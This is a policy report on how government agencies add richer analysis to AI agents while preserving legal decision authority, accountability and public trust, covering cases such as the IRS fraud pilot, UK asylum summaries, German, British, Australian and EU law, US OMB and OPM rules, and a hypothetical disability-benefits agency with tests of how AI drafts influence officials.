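# Adding deeper analysis to government agencies' AI agents while keeping accountability, legal authority and public trust

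## What agencies are adding to their AI agents, and what is at stake

Governments have run casework on computers for decades, and nearly all of the richer ones now use some artificial intelligence (AI). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, reports in *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) that 35 of the 36 countries it surveyed said they used AI in at least one area of government. More recently, governments have added AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps towards a goal, using software tools, with limited direction at each step. Some agencies now want their agents to do richer analysis, which goes beyond retrieving documents or applying fixed rules. Such an agent might read and assess a claimant's whole medical file before any official has opened it, although the official is still accountable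 for the result.

Older software works differently from agents, as some examples in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) show. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a scoring model that rates a family's risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. The score comes from a formula learned from past records, and an auditor can inspect the weight on each variable. New York City's MyCity chatbot answers business owners' questions in ordinary language. It could only give advice, and it wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Estonia's Bürokratt began as a scripted chatbot, but the government is now turning it into an early agent by rebuilding it around a language model that queries public databases on its own initiative. Its planners eventually want it to coordinate the agents of different government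 bodies.

The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses "agentic AI" only for several coordinated agents that pursue complex goals over long periods. In a wider sense, an agentic system is one or more agents together with the tools, data, permissions and people around them. The wider sense suits government better because the permissions and people largely determine what an agent can do to a citizen.

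### Four kinds of richer analysis

Weighing a whole case file is the closest to ordinary casework. The system gathers the documents in one person's case, extracts the relevant facts, notes conflicts between them, compares them with the legal test and writes a summary or a draft. *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is piloting an agent for part of this work on suspected tax fraud. Machine-learning models already pick out anomalous tax returns, which the IRS then compares with other data to find those at high risk of fraud or identity theft. After that, the agent would read the taxpayer's response, summarise it, build a case and hand the case to an employee when a decision is needed. Jim Clifford, the IRS official who described the pilot, called these steps "rote" and gave no date for deployment.

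Prediction estimates something unknown about a case from patterns in earlier ones. Brazil's Alice system scans public procurement for signs of fraud, error and inefficiency. The OECD reports that it analysed nearly 191,000 acquisitions in 2023 and triggered 203 audits, and that the time to process an audit fell from 400 days to 8. These figures don't show how many of the audits found anything wrong or how much Alice missed.

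Simulation estimates what would happen under a proposed rule. A tax-and-benefit model takes data on households, recalculates each household's taxes and payments under the new rule and adds up the differences. HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, is exploring wider use of one such model, PolicyEngine, to advise on how tax and welfare measures affect households. Its record of the tool notes that people underreport their income and benefits, a weakness that better software will not fix. Causal estimation tries to separate the effect of a past measure from what would have happened anyway. The OECD's *AI in Government* describes something close to this, an assessment of more than 1,500 environmental policies in 41 countries to find the combinations that reduced emissions.

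Comparing policy options requires somebody to decide how much a lower cost counts against, say, a longer wait. The nearest government example is a plan in Indonesia. According to GovInsider's *Indonesia to use agentic AI for smarter, faster policy analysis*, the Ministry of State Secretariat intends to use agents for policy analysis that informs the President and Vice-President, work its staff have so far done by hand. In the OECD survey, only 13 of 36 countries used AI to support policymaking, while 31 used it for internal processes.

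Only the American and Indonesian examples involve agents. Alice and PolicyEngine are other kinds of software, though an agent could use such tools and include their results in a recommendation.

### An invented benefits agency

Disability benefits are a useful example because the files are long and a wrong decision can cost someone their income. A hypothetical benefits agency, whose figures are all invented, receives 40,000 disability claims a year. Its AI agent reads each file, weighs the medical evidence and drafts a recommendation to award or refuse the benefit. An official then spends 20 minutes reviewing the claim and signs the decision. Five per cent of the recommendations are wrong, meaning that a careful official with the full file and unlimited time would have reached the other result.

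That makes 2,000 wrong recommendations a year, or about eight every working day. The reviews take 13,333 hours a year, roughly the working time of eight full-time officials. How many of the 2,000 errors reach a claimant depends on how many the officials catch in those 20 minutes. An official who tried to reread all of a 300-page file in that time would have four seconds a page.

Real agencies work on a much larger scale. More than 2.1 million people sought help from US disability programmes in fiscal 2025, according to the Social Security Administration's *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* (2026). The American test for adults, which the agency's slides set out in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Medical Record* (2026), shows what "weighing the medical evidence" involves:

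1. Is the claimant earning above a set limit ($1,690 a month in 2026 for most people)?
2. Is there a severe impairment that has lasted, or should last, at least 12 months, or that should end in death?
3. Does it meet or equal an entry in an official list of impairments?
4. If not, can the claimant still do their past work?
5. Can they adjust to other work, given their age, education and experience?

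The earnings question is close to a lookup. The last two steps depend on the most a person can still do in a work setting despite their limitations. The official has to infer that from laboratory findings, doctors' opinions, the history of the illness and the claimant's own account, so two careful people can read the same file and disagree.

The Social Security Administration already has software for parts of this. Its IMAGEN tool turns the clinical text in health records into data so officials can find the relevant passages, according to ACT-IAC's *Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation (IMAGEN)*. A project described in the Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* is also expected to flag possible problems in the written reasons for decisions and give officials feedback as they work. The invented agent goes further and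 recommends the outcome.

### Accountability, authority, trust and legitimacy

An agency can lose any one of these while keeping most of the others, though people often use the words interchangeably.

Accountability has the most exact definition. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a court, a parliament or an audit office, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insisted on the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only supplying information. The consequences can be informal, and they can come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish but can still be effective in getting a wrong put right. Publishing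 information does not meet this definition, because nobody in particular has to examine it. Nor does consulting the public beforehand, because it involves no judgement on what the agency then did. An AI agent cannot be the actor, because it has no post to lose and no budget for a parliament to cut.

Decision authority is the legal power of a named office or person to make a particular official decision. Public trust is people's willingness to rely on an agency, for good reasons or bad ones. Legitimacy means holding power rightfully, through law, fair procedure and public consent.

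In the invented agency, legal authority, accountability, trust and legitimacy can each fail while the others hold. Legal authority fails when a clerk without the necessary delegation signs a batch of awards, even if the agency has a rightful role, a tribunal can still question it and claimants are content. Accountability fails when the right official signs every decision and the public is satisfied, but the agency kept no record of how the agent treated the evidence. When the tribunal asks why a specialist's report was given no weight, the official can only repeat the agent's draft. Trust can fail because of a scandal in another department, news of which may keep eligible people from applying to an agency that is lawful, answerable and accurate. Legitimacy can fail when the agency has the legal power to tell its agent to give less weight to reports of pain, answers to its auditors and keeps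 the confidence of most voters, but never gave people with painful conditions a fair hearing.

### Settling a case without deciding it

The central difficulty is that an agent's analysis can determine the outcome of a case even when an employee formally decides it. Clifford told Bracken that judgement in IRS fraud cases will stay with people. Even if it does, the employee sees the case that the agent built and may never consider a receipt that the agent's summary omits.

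The UK Home Office has tested a simpler tool that raises the same problem. It uses a language model to summarise the transcripts of asylum interviews, and the Home Office says that it does not and cannot replace any part of the decision. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, likewise calls it an aid that officials cannot use to decide a claim. The campaigners at Open Rights Group reply that summaries leave things out, and that these omissions may change outcomes in ways nobody can see. The campaigners have the better argument on this point. The pilots suggested that the tool saves 23 minutes per case in reviewing transcripts, but officials save that time by relying on the summary instead of the full transcript, so they could miss what it leaves out. Checking every summary against its transcript would take up much of the time saved.

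Specialists checked every summary before it was used in the pilot and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. Even after this screening, which a busy office may not be able to repeat, 23% of the people who used the remaining summaries were not fully confident in them. Applicants are badly placed to catch errors that officials miss. A legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration-law information service, notes that they neither see the tools' output nor learn that the Home Office is using AI on their claim.

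Deeper analysis is harder to check. An auditor can read the weights in Allegheny County's formula, but to check a draft based on 300 pages of medical evidence, an official has to reassess much of that evidence, and there may still be no agreed answer to compare the draft with. *Technical Capabilities and Considerations for the Use of AI* (Kawamoto, 2026) includes slides from a workshop on disability evaluation by Vincent Liu of The Permanente Medical Group, a US medical practice. Liu lists ambiguous "ground truth" (the lack of a clear right answer), output that varies between runs and frequent model changes among the reasons why generative AI is hard to monitor. Rystrøm and colleagues add that a language model's explanation can be persuasive without reflecting the basis of its output, which contributes to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking.

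Officials also need time to check, and some agencies are short of it. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Rojas would still give unattended agents only minimal privileges and monitor them continuously. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping a human in the loop.

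### The harm that thin analysis does

The older way of working is also risky. Several US states run benefit systems on hand-written rules, and Rystrøm and colleagues note that these systems failed mostly because someone coded the rules incorrectly or distorted the policy in the process. They also point out that a rule refusing benefits after six months of continuous unemployment looks neutral but may exclude women on maternity leave. A system that read the whole file could detect the leave.

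Delay also does harm. The US backlog of disability claims fell from 1.27 million over 20 months but still stood at 830,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026). Human decisions are also often inconsistent. IMAGEN's stated aims include more consistent determinations, and an agency would be unlikely to pay for software that flags faults in its officials' written reasons if those faults were rare. The OECD counts failure to adopt AI as a risk in itself because governments miss chances to improve services.

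Those are reasons to try richer analysis, but they are weaker evidence that it works, because adding AI can make a service worse. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of records on a programme that uses AI to help evaluate requests for approval before treatment under Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme. The records show widespread delays and denials, and include reports of harm to patients, though these reports do not measure the rate of harm. Cohen writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group that sued to get the records. *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) covers the Department of Veterans Affairs, where officials say that AI will not replace the people who process claims, while a member of Congress says that some of those people report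 incorrect information from the tools.

### How little research there is on agents

*Governing with agentic AI*, published by the OECD in September 2026, introduces the organisation's new Working Group on Agentic AI in Government. The group's members come from governments with different laws and technical capacities, but they share the view that the capabilities of agentic AI are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. The OECD's survey suggests that governance also lags for AI in general, since only 11 of 36 countries audit systems after deployment and only 10 report any measurement of impact.

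Research is further behind. In a June 2026 paper, Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 much-cited papers on AI in public administration and digital government from 2019 to 2025, and classified none of them as a study of an agentic system. Nineteen studied models whose learned logic even experts cannot inspect, and 11 studied general-purpose systems such as language models. Another 50, or 55%, gave too little detail to tell what kind of system they studied. Timing may explain some of the gap, since agents only began to emerge in 2023 and choosing papers by citations favours older work.

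Most of the available evidence therefore concerns other kinds of system, and some of it applies to agents better than the rest. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that findings about chatbots, where a person can review each output, do not transfer to agents that act across several systems without review at each step. In the invented agency, research on how officials treat a score or a written recommendation is still relevant to the final 20 minutes, when the official accepts or rejects a finished draft. Experience with notices, appeals and compensation also applies, because the agency owes those to claimants whatever software it runs. The older studies are of little use for learning which records the agent requested or passed over in the earlier steps, or whether a misreading near the start affected everything after it. Only tests of agents can provide that evidence. Until there are more of them,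 failures in simpler systems can show what might go wrong, but they are a poor guide to how often it will.

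## Settling who may decide, and when analysis becomes the decision

A refusal of disability benefit is lawful only if whoever makes it has the power to make it. In the invented benefits agency, a statute gives that power to the head of the agency, who has delegated it in writing to officials above a certain grade. Neither document mentions an AI agent. The agency's lawyers must therefore determine whether the law allows a machine to exercise the power. If it doesn't, they must decide whether an official is still exercising that power when the agent has read the file and drafted the answer.

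### Whether a machine may use the power

Germany has the plainest rule. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act (reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*) has let authorities issue a fully automated decision only if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice about what to do once the facts are clear. A margin of assessment is latitude in judging whether a case meets a legal condition, and courts defer to the authority's judgement within that margin.

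Permission to automate can be very narrow. Germany's regional broadcasters may automate their notices about the broadcasting fee under Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, but again only where the decision requires no judgment. A text from the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, a state parliament, combines the federal rule with a duty to consider relevant facts that a person reports but the automatic process would miss.

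The German rule restricts a disability agency less than it appears to. German courts recheck most factual and medical judgements for themselves, so a hard question about someone's capacity for work does not necessarily involve a margin of assessment. Social benefits also mostly fall under a separate code, Book X of the Social Code, whose section 31a permits full automation wherever there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. Someone has to notice such a reason, and if only the agent reads the whole file, its analysis determines whether an official ever looks at it.

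The federal government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026), a bill to cut red tape, amended the Administrative Procedure Act but, as introduced in January, left section 35a unchanged. Parliament passed the bill in May and June, according to the government's *Erster Fortschrittsbericht zur Föderalen Modernisierungsagenda* (2026), and the government planned to put a further reform of the Act to the cabinet in the last quarter of the year.

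Austria starts from a stricter position. Its general procedure law requires a human to approve each decision, which conflicts with full automation, according to explanatory notes from Parlament Österreich, the national parliament. The Bundeskanzleramt's government bill *AVG-Novelle Digitale Verwaltung* (2026) is meant to give fully automated procedures a legal basis.

The British starting point is *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), in which the owners of a factory requisitioned in wartime objected that an official had made the decision instead of the minister. Lord Greene held that ministers have too many functions to perform them all in person, so an official's decision is legally the minister's, and the minister answers for it to Parliament. Lawyers call this the Carltona principle. It is unsettled whether the principle extends to software. A minister can answer to Parliament for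 a computer, but Lord Greene's reasoning also depends on the minister having entrusted the work to a responsible official.

For social security, Parliament removed the doubt with section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, which lets a computer make any decision under the listed benefit laws that an officer could make for the Secretary of State. An officer must be responsible for the computer's operation, but that is a much narrower duty than being responsible for a particular person's claim. Unlike Germany's section 35a, section 2 has no exception for discretionary decisions. A British version of the invented agency could probably let its agent decide claims alone without exceeding its powers, although data protection law and the ordinary duties of fairness and rationality would still apply.

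In Australia, the lack of such a provision worked against a taxpayer. Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest, and in 2014 the tax office sent him a letter saying that a lump sum of about A$839,000 would settle the account. He borrowed money and paid. The office later demanded more interest and said an officer had keyed details into a computer template without deciding to waive anything. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court agreed with the office. They held that a decision needs a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that the letter was only an outward expression. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with automated systems.

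The template in that case was far simpler than an AI agent, but the majority's reasoning creates a problem for agencies that use agents. If nobody at the agency reached a conclusion, the agency might disown a letter awarding a benefit, and a claimant who was refused might have no decision to appeal against. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 closes this gap in Australian social security law by treating a decision made by an authorised computer program as the Secretary's own. An agency without such a provision should get one before it lets an agent issue anything.

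American lawyers have debated this as a constitutional question, because Congress may delegate power to an agency only with an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that machine learning can fit within this doctrine. They reasoned that a learning algorithm needs a precisely stated objective, so the people who set it have to be clearer than many statutes are, and that software has no private interest to pursue at the public's expense. Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron were much more critical in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021). They argued that legislatures trust agencies with power because agencies have expertise and can respond to circumstances, and that an agency undermines this justification when it passes the work to software.

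Coglianese and Lehr's argument suits a model that predicts one defined outcome better than it suits a language-model agent, because a developer chose the agent's training objective for other purposes and the agency directs it with instructions in ordinary prose. Calo and Citron question whether agencies deserve their power, so a court could accept their objection and still find a particular use of software lawful.

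*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs* (Caputo, 2025) takes a more practical approach, drawing on how legislatures and courts supervise agencies that know more than they do. Its lessons include delegating for limited purposes, never delegating some matters, and demanding the true reasons for a decision instead of plausible ones invented afterwards. The paper is about using AI to govern AI, but the demand for true reasons is also relevant to benefits decisions. If an official refused a claim because the agent recommended refusal, an explanation assembled later from the medical file would not give the true reason.

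### When advice has become the decision

An agency can try to avoid all this by keeping an official at the end of the process. Whether that works depends on how heavily the official relies on the machine.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. In this case, a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, which SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, had calculated automatically. The bank had made the lending decision, but according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges were also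 worried about a gap in protection, since the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing.

Under the ruling, if officials at an EU benefits agency draw strongly on the agent's recommendation, that recommendation may count as the decision even though an official signs it. The GDPR then requires the person's explicit consent, a contract that makes the automation necessary, or a law that authorises it with safeguards. A benefits agency would realistically need the authorising law, so its lawyers would again have to look for a statutory power. The ruling may not fit agencies exactly, because SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, and the gap that worried the judges is smaller when one agency runs the agent and signs the decision. The court also did not say how much reliance counts as "strongly".

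Canada largely avoids the argument over when analysis becomes a decision, because the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it. A federal department answers a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels according to how serious and lasting its effects could be. The system may decide without a person's direct involvement at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two. The invented agency could not avoid the Directive by calling its agent an adviser, and the agent could well land on the third level, since a wrongful refusal can cost someone months of income. The weakness of this approach is that the person's final decision can still be a formality.

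### The American test

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets management rules for US federal agencies. OMB's memorandum on AI is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually known as M-25-21. It was still in force in late August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) named it as the controlling text.

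Under M-25-21, an AI system is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights, health, employment and access to critical government services. Because the test is "a" principal basis, an output can qualify even if it is one of several. OMB states that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency can't exempt its agent just by adding a reviewer.

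OMB presumes 15 categories of AI use to be high-impact. They include deciding requests for critical federal benefits, checking whether people still qualify, detecting benefit fraud, assessing the risk posed by asylum seekers, and screening, hiring or dismissing federal employees. An agency can rebut the presumption, but an official must give its chief AI officer written reasons. The usual ground, according to a footnote, is that AI forms part of the process but its output is not a principal basis for the result. If the invented agency were American and federal, it would start from the presumption that its agent is high-impact.

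A high-impact label leads to seven requirements. The agency must:

1. test the system before deployment, in ways that reflect real-world outcomes;
2. complete an impact assessment, with an independent internal review and a signature from whoever accepts the risk;
3. monitor performance and look for harm after deployment;
4. train the people who operate the system and act on its output;
5. provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
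6. give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
7. let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document these practices for existing high-impact uses. An agency that cannot comply must safely stop using the AI function.

An agency can be excused from the required practices through a pilot exemption or a waiver. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency applies the practices where practicable. OMB sets no maximum size or length. If the invented agency ran a pilot on 2,000 claims, its 5% error rate would still produce 100 wrong recommendations about real people. The chief AI officer may waive a requirement after finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety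 or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this responsibility, and must recertify the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary.

The memorandum does not cover software that follows only human-written rules, although coding errors in such software have caused much of the harm in state benefit systems. It also creates no rights for the public, so a claimant could not sue an agency simply for ignoring it.

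Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compared M-25-21 with the 2024 version it replaced and found that most of the structure stayed the same under the new president. However, agencies no longer have to notify people harmed by an AI-enabled decision or offer a way to opt out. Friedler contributed to the 2024 memorandum and so has a stake in the comparison, but the deletions are plain from the texts. Without notice, a claimant may not know there is an agent's analysis to challenge.

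The 2024 memorandum already used the "principal basis" wording. Friedler and Selbst contrast it with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House paper that covered systems with the potential to "meaningfully impact" people's rights or access to services. The invented agent would clearly meet the broader wording, but the agency could argue that the agent falls outside the narrower one because the official's review is the real basis for each decision.

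### What happened at the deadline

The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by 3 April. The most complete response in its article, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, came from the Department of Veterans Affairs, which had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact AI uses. It had also retired four others or moved them back to the pre-deployment stage. The Department of Labor reported no active uses that broke the rules and listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information.

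Other results were less reassuring. A NASA spokesperson said that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but the agency's inventory listed the independent review as incomplete and the monitoring arrangements as still in progress. The State Department had no information on appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had not posted updated inventories and did not respond to FedScoop. Homeland Security had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Its high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that law enforcement agents use to photograph people and check their identity against a biometric database.

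Agencies removed some systems from the high-impact category by reclassifying them. The Department of Energy did this for two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did it for an AI-powered records management system. Both changes could be reasonable. Copilot, for example, is a general office assistant, and most of its uses don't determine anyone's rights. But reclassification removed the duty to test and monitor these systems just as the deadline for meeting it arrived, and Energy did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment. An outsider can't tell from this whether the original labels were too cautious or the agencies changed them to avoid the duty.

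Agencies made little use of waivers. FedScoop found one at the Energy Department's Los Alamos laboratory, where the chief AI officer had waived independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned, even though the inventory classed the tool as not high-impact and it therefore needed no waiver. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, expected waivers to become more common. They may not, because an agency that reclassifies a system as not high-impact avoids all seven requirements and does not have to renew the decision every year.

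### The hiring memo

On 27 August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, gave the most detailed interpretation of the test. OPM considers four uses of AI in hiring generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements and related documents, helping officials evaluate applicants, checking files for completeness before a job offer, and analysing past hiring in aggregate. OPM consulted OMB, but these are OPM's own views, and each agency must still make and document its own determination.

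OPM argues that whether an AI use is high-impact depends on what justifies the decision. If an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, that review justifies the decision and the AI output generally does not. OPM calls the inquiry "functional, not formal". The use is high-impact if the official merely ratifies the AI's output or gives written reasons that only repeat the AI's. A score that nobody can trace to the adopted criteria and the applicant's own answers probably also counts as a principal basis for the decision, even if an official certifies it.

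There is a reasonable case for reading the test this narrowly. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, makes it in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, where he argues that an employee who tries AI risks being accused of misuse, while other parts of the agency get the benefits of faster hiring. Agencies were unsure of the rules and had been treating any AI in hiring as high-impact. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80, and good applicants accept other jobs. Starr does not mention it, but broad classification also leaves reviewers less time to assess the tool that ranks applicants, because they must assess every drafting tool too.

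Anex-Ries welcomed the clear instructions but objected to their effect. He told FedScoop (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026) that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates can strongly influence who gets the job without being subject to the safeguards. He had seen similar reasoning in the inventories of several agencies, which often classify a tool as not high-impact if it does not directly make the decision.

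OPM's written test is stricter than that logic, and an agency that followed it to the letter would have a good answer to the criticism. For applicant-level decisions, OPM expects the official to consider the entire application package as well as the AI's summary, and to be able to reach the same result from the source documents. As with the Home Office's asylum summaries, that reading would use up much of the time the AI saves, so an agency that reports large time savings on each decision weakens its claim that officials review the record independently. By the same standard, the invented agency's official, with 20 minutes for a 300-page file, could not plausibly claim the exemption.

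Another weakness in how agencies apply the test is that uses they class as not high-impact escape M-25-21's required testing and monitoring, which might have shown that officials were simply approving the AI's output. OPM partly fills the gap by calling for accuracy checks on samples and by telling agencies to revisit a determination if audits show that the review isn't working. But it does not require agencies to measure how much the AI's output changes officials' decisions.

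### Measuring influence on 500 closed files

The invented agency can measure that directly. It gives 500 closed disability files to officials who have not seen them before. For 250 files chosen at random, the official receives the agent's original recommendation. For the other 250, the agency reverses the recommendation, from award to refusal or from refusal to award, and has the agent write the most convincing draft it can for the new result, because officials would too easily spot a draft that contradicted its own final line. Officials get the usual 20 minutes a file and do not know which recommendations have been reversed. No claimant's benefit changes, as long as the agency keeps the altered drafts out of its live records. The work takes about 167 hours, a tenth of one official's year.

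The agency then counts how often the officials' decisions match the agent's original recommendation. Suppose they match in 225 of the 250 unaltered files (90%) and 150 of the 250 reversed ones (60%), a difference of 30 percentage points. The difference would be near zero if officials ignored the agent and 100 points if they always followed it. With 250 files in each half, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the true difference probably lies between 23 and 37.

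Comparing the number of awards in each half would not reliably show whether officials had followed the drafts. If the agent had recommended an award in half the files, the reversal would create as many award recommendations as it removed, so the award rates could be equal even if officials had followed every draft.

A 30-point difference means that the recommendation determined the outcome in about three files in ten. Given the same evidence and the opposite recommendation, officials would have decided the other way. Over 40,000 claims, that is 12,000 people a year. Most of them would still get the right result, because most of the agent's recommendations are right. But officials accepted 100 of the 250 reversed recommendations, nearly all of which were wrong. If they accepted the same share of the agent's 2,000 real errors, about 800 would reach claimants each year. The real number could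 be higher, since the agent's own mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones.

The average can also hide which files the draft influences most. Suppose that 350 files are clear and 150 depend on the difficult last steps of the disability test, where the official must judge what work someone can still do. If officials ignored the draft in every clear file and followed it in every difficult one, the difference would also be 30 points, but the agent would be deciding the difficult files. The agency should report results separately for clear and difficult files, and for recommended awards and refusals, even though figures for smaller groups are less precise.

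None of these laws and policies states how large a difference turns advice into a decision. The EU court wrote "draws strongly" and OMB wrote "a principal basis". A single number would be hard to defend, because a 30-point difference is more serious for a disabled person's income than for a parking permit. An agency could also stay below a fixed limit by filling its sample with easy files. A more basic problem is that the experiment measures what caused the outcome, while lawyers usually ask what justified it. If a draft draws an official's attention to a decisive hospital report, and the official then reads and relies on it, the report justifies the outcome even though the draft changed it.

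The test is still useful evidence, especially against an agency's claim that its officials decide independently. OPM requires that the official would reach the same result from the source documents. Officials whose answers change with the draft in three files out of ten do not meet that condition, whatever they write in the file. A small difference would be weaker evidence in the agency's favour, because the agent might leave the same specialist's report out of both versions of its draft. Officials might then make the same mistake in both halves, and the test would show no influence. To detect that, the agency would need a third group of files, which officials decide from the full record, with no draft and enough time to read everything.

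## Choosing the analysis and testing it before use

If the agent's drafts change what officials decide in some files, the agency has to know how good the drafts are. It can influence their quality before any claimant is affected, first when it chooses the kind of analysis and again when it tests that analysis on old files.

### The least complex method that answers the question

The choice of analysis should start from what the official needs to know. For the earnings question in the disability test, a fixed rule that compares a payroll record with the limit is enough. A language model would add new ways to get the answer wrong without improving the answer. Programmers sometimes code rules wrongly, but a tester can catch many of these mistakes by running a few claims just above and just below the limit.

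A simple statistical model combines a handful of variables, with weights that anyone can read. It suits a question that comes up thousands of times and whose answer the agency later learns. The invented benefits agency might use one to predict which claimants will need a medical examination, so that it can book appointments early, and the agency would know within months which predictions were right. The same kind of model would predict poorly who deserves an award, because the only past answers are officials' own decisions, and the model would reproduce their mistakes too.

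Some questions should stay with a human analyst. If only a dozen claims a year involve a particular rare disease, a specialist can read those files for less than it would cost to build and test software, and the agency would never have enough of them for a convincing test. A person should also handle questions where the disagreement is about values, such as how much weight to give reports of pain.

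Language models are most useful when the evidence is long and unstructured. Even then, the agency can fix the sequence of steps, such as extracting the diagnoses, listing the doctors' opinions and summarising each one. An agent that chooses its own next step is worth the extra risk only if the right steps differ from file to file. For example, a hospital letter might mention an operation whose report is missing, and somebody has to notice the gap and request the report. In the disability test, choosing steps case by case is most likely to matter for the last two questions, about past work and other work.

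The simplest method may be a newer one. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a British tool that sorts responses to public consultations into themes. Its developers found that language models alone performed as well as or better than designs that combined them with older machine-learning techniques such as clustering.

### How faults add up over ten steps

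Extra steps make an agent less reliable, even when each step is rarely wrong. Suppose the disability agent takes ten steps to produce a draft and gets each one right 99.5% of the time. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, about 95.1% of files (0.995¹⁰) will be free of errors. The other 4.9%, nearly 2,000 files a year, will contain at least one. These files would account for almost all of the agent's wrong recommendations if every error changed the outcome, although many errors would not. With 30 steps, 14% of files would contain an error. To keep the share to 1% with ten steps, the agent would have to get each step right 99.9% of the time.

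Both assumptions affect the result. If the faults cluster in the same files, perhaps because of poor scans, they affect fewer claimants. If every step fails on the same files, only 0.5% of files are faulty. A later step may also catch an earlier mistake. But an early misreading can cause further errors, which make a faulty file worse without increasing the number of faulty files. Testing each step separately helps the agency find the weakest one, but the agency also has to test the whole sequence, because in real use each step works on what the previous steps produced.

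### A test plan for the disability agent

Before anyone sees test results, the agency should write down which error matters most and what result counts as a pass. A wrongful refusal usually does more harm than a wrongful award, which costs public money that the agency may be able to recover. A single accuracy figure does not distinguish between these errors. An agent that wrongly refuses claims in 5% of files harms claimants more than one that is wrong in 6% of files, mostly by making wrongful awards.

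The pass mark also depends on how well officials do now. To measure this, ordinary officials decide a sample of files under their usual time pressure, and a panel of experienced colleagues decides the same files with no time limit, all without seeing the agent's draft. If the officials are wrong in 8% of files, an agent that is wrong in 5% looks like an improvement, but if they are wrong in 3%, it doesn't. The panel members should first decide the files separately to show how often they disagree, because the more they disagree, the less precisely anyone can score the agent.

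The test files should be drawn at random from recent real claims, with their faint scans and contradictory letters left in. Staff need to remove the decision letter and everything added after it, or the agent may find the answer in the file. They also can't assume the original decision was correct, because some decisions were wrong and appeals correct only those that a claimant challenged.

A good overall result can hide a bad one for a smaller group, such as people with a mental illness or those who gave evidence through an interpreter. The Department for Transport's team looked for such differences in 3,612 responses and found no systematic ones. But only 11 respondents were aged 70 or over, and only seven had no formal qualifications, so the team could not analyse either group. The benefits agency would have to include extra files from its smaller groups and report their results separately.

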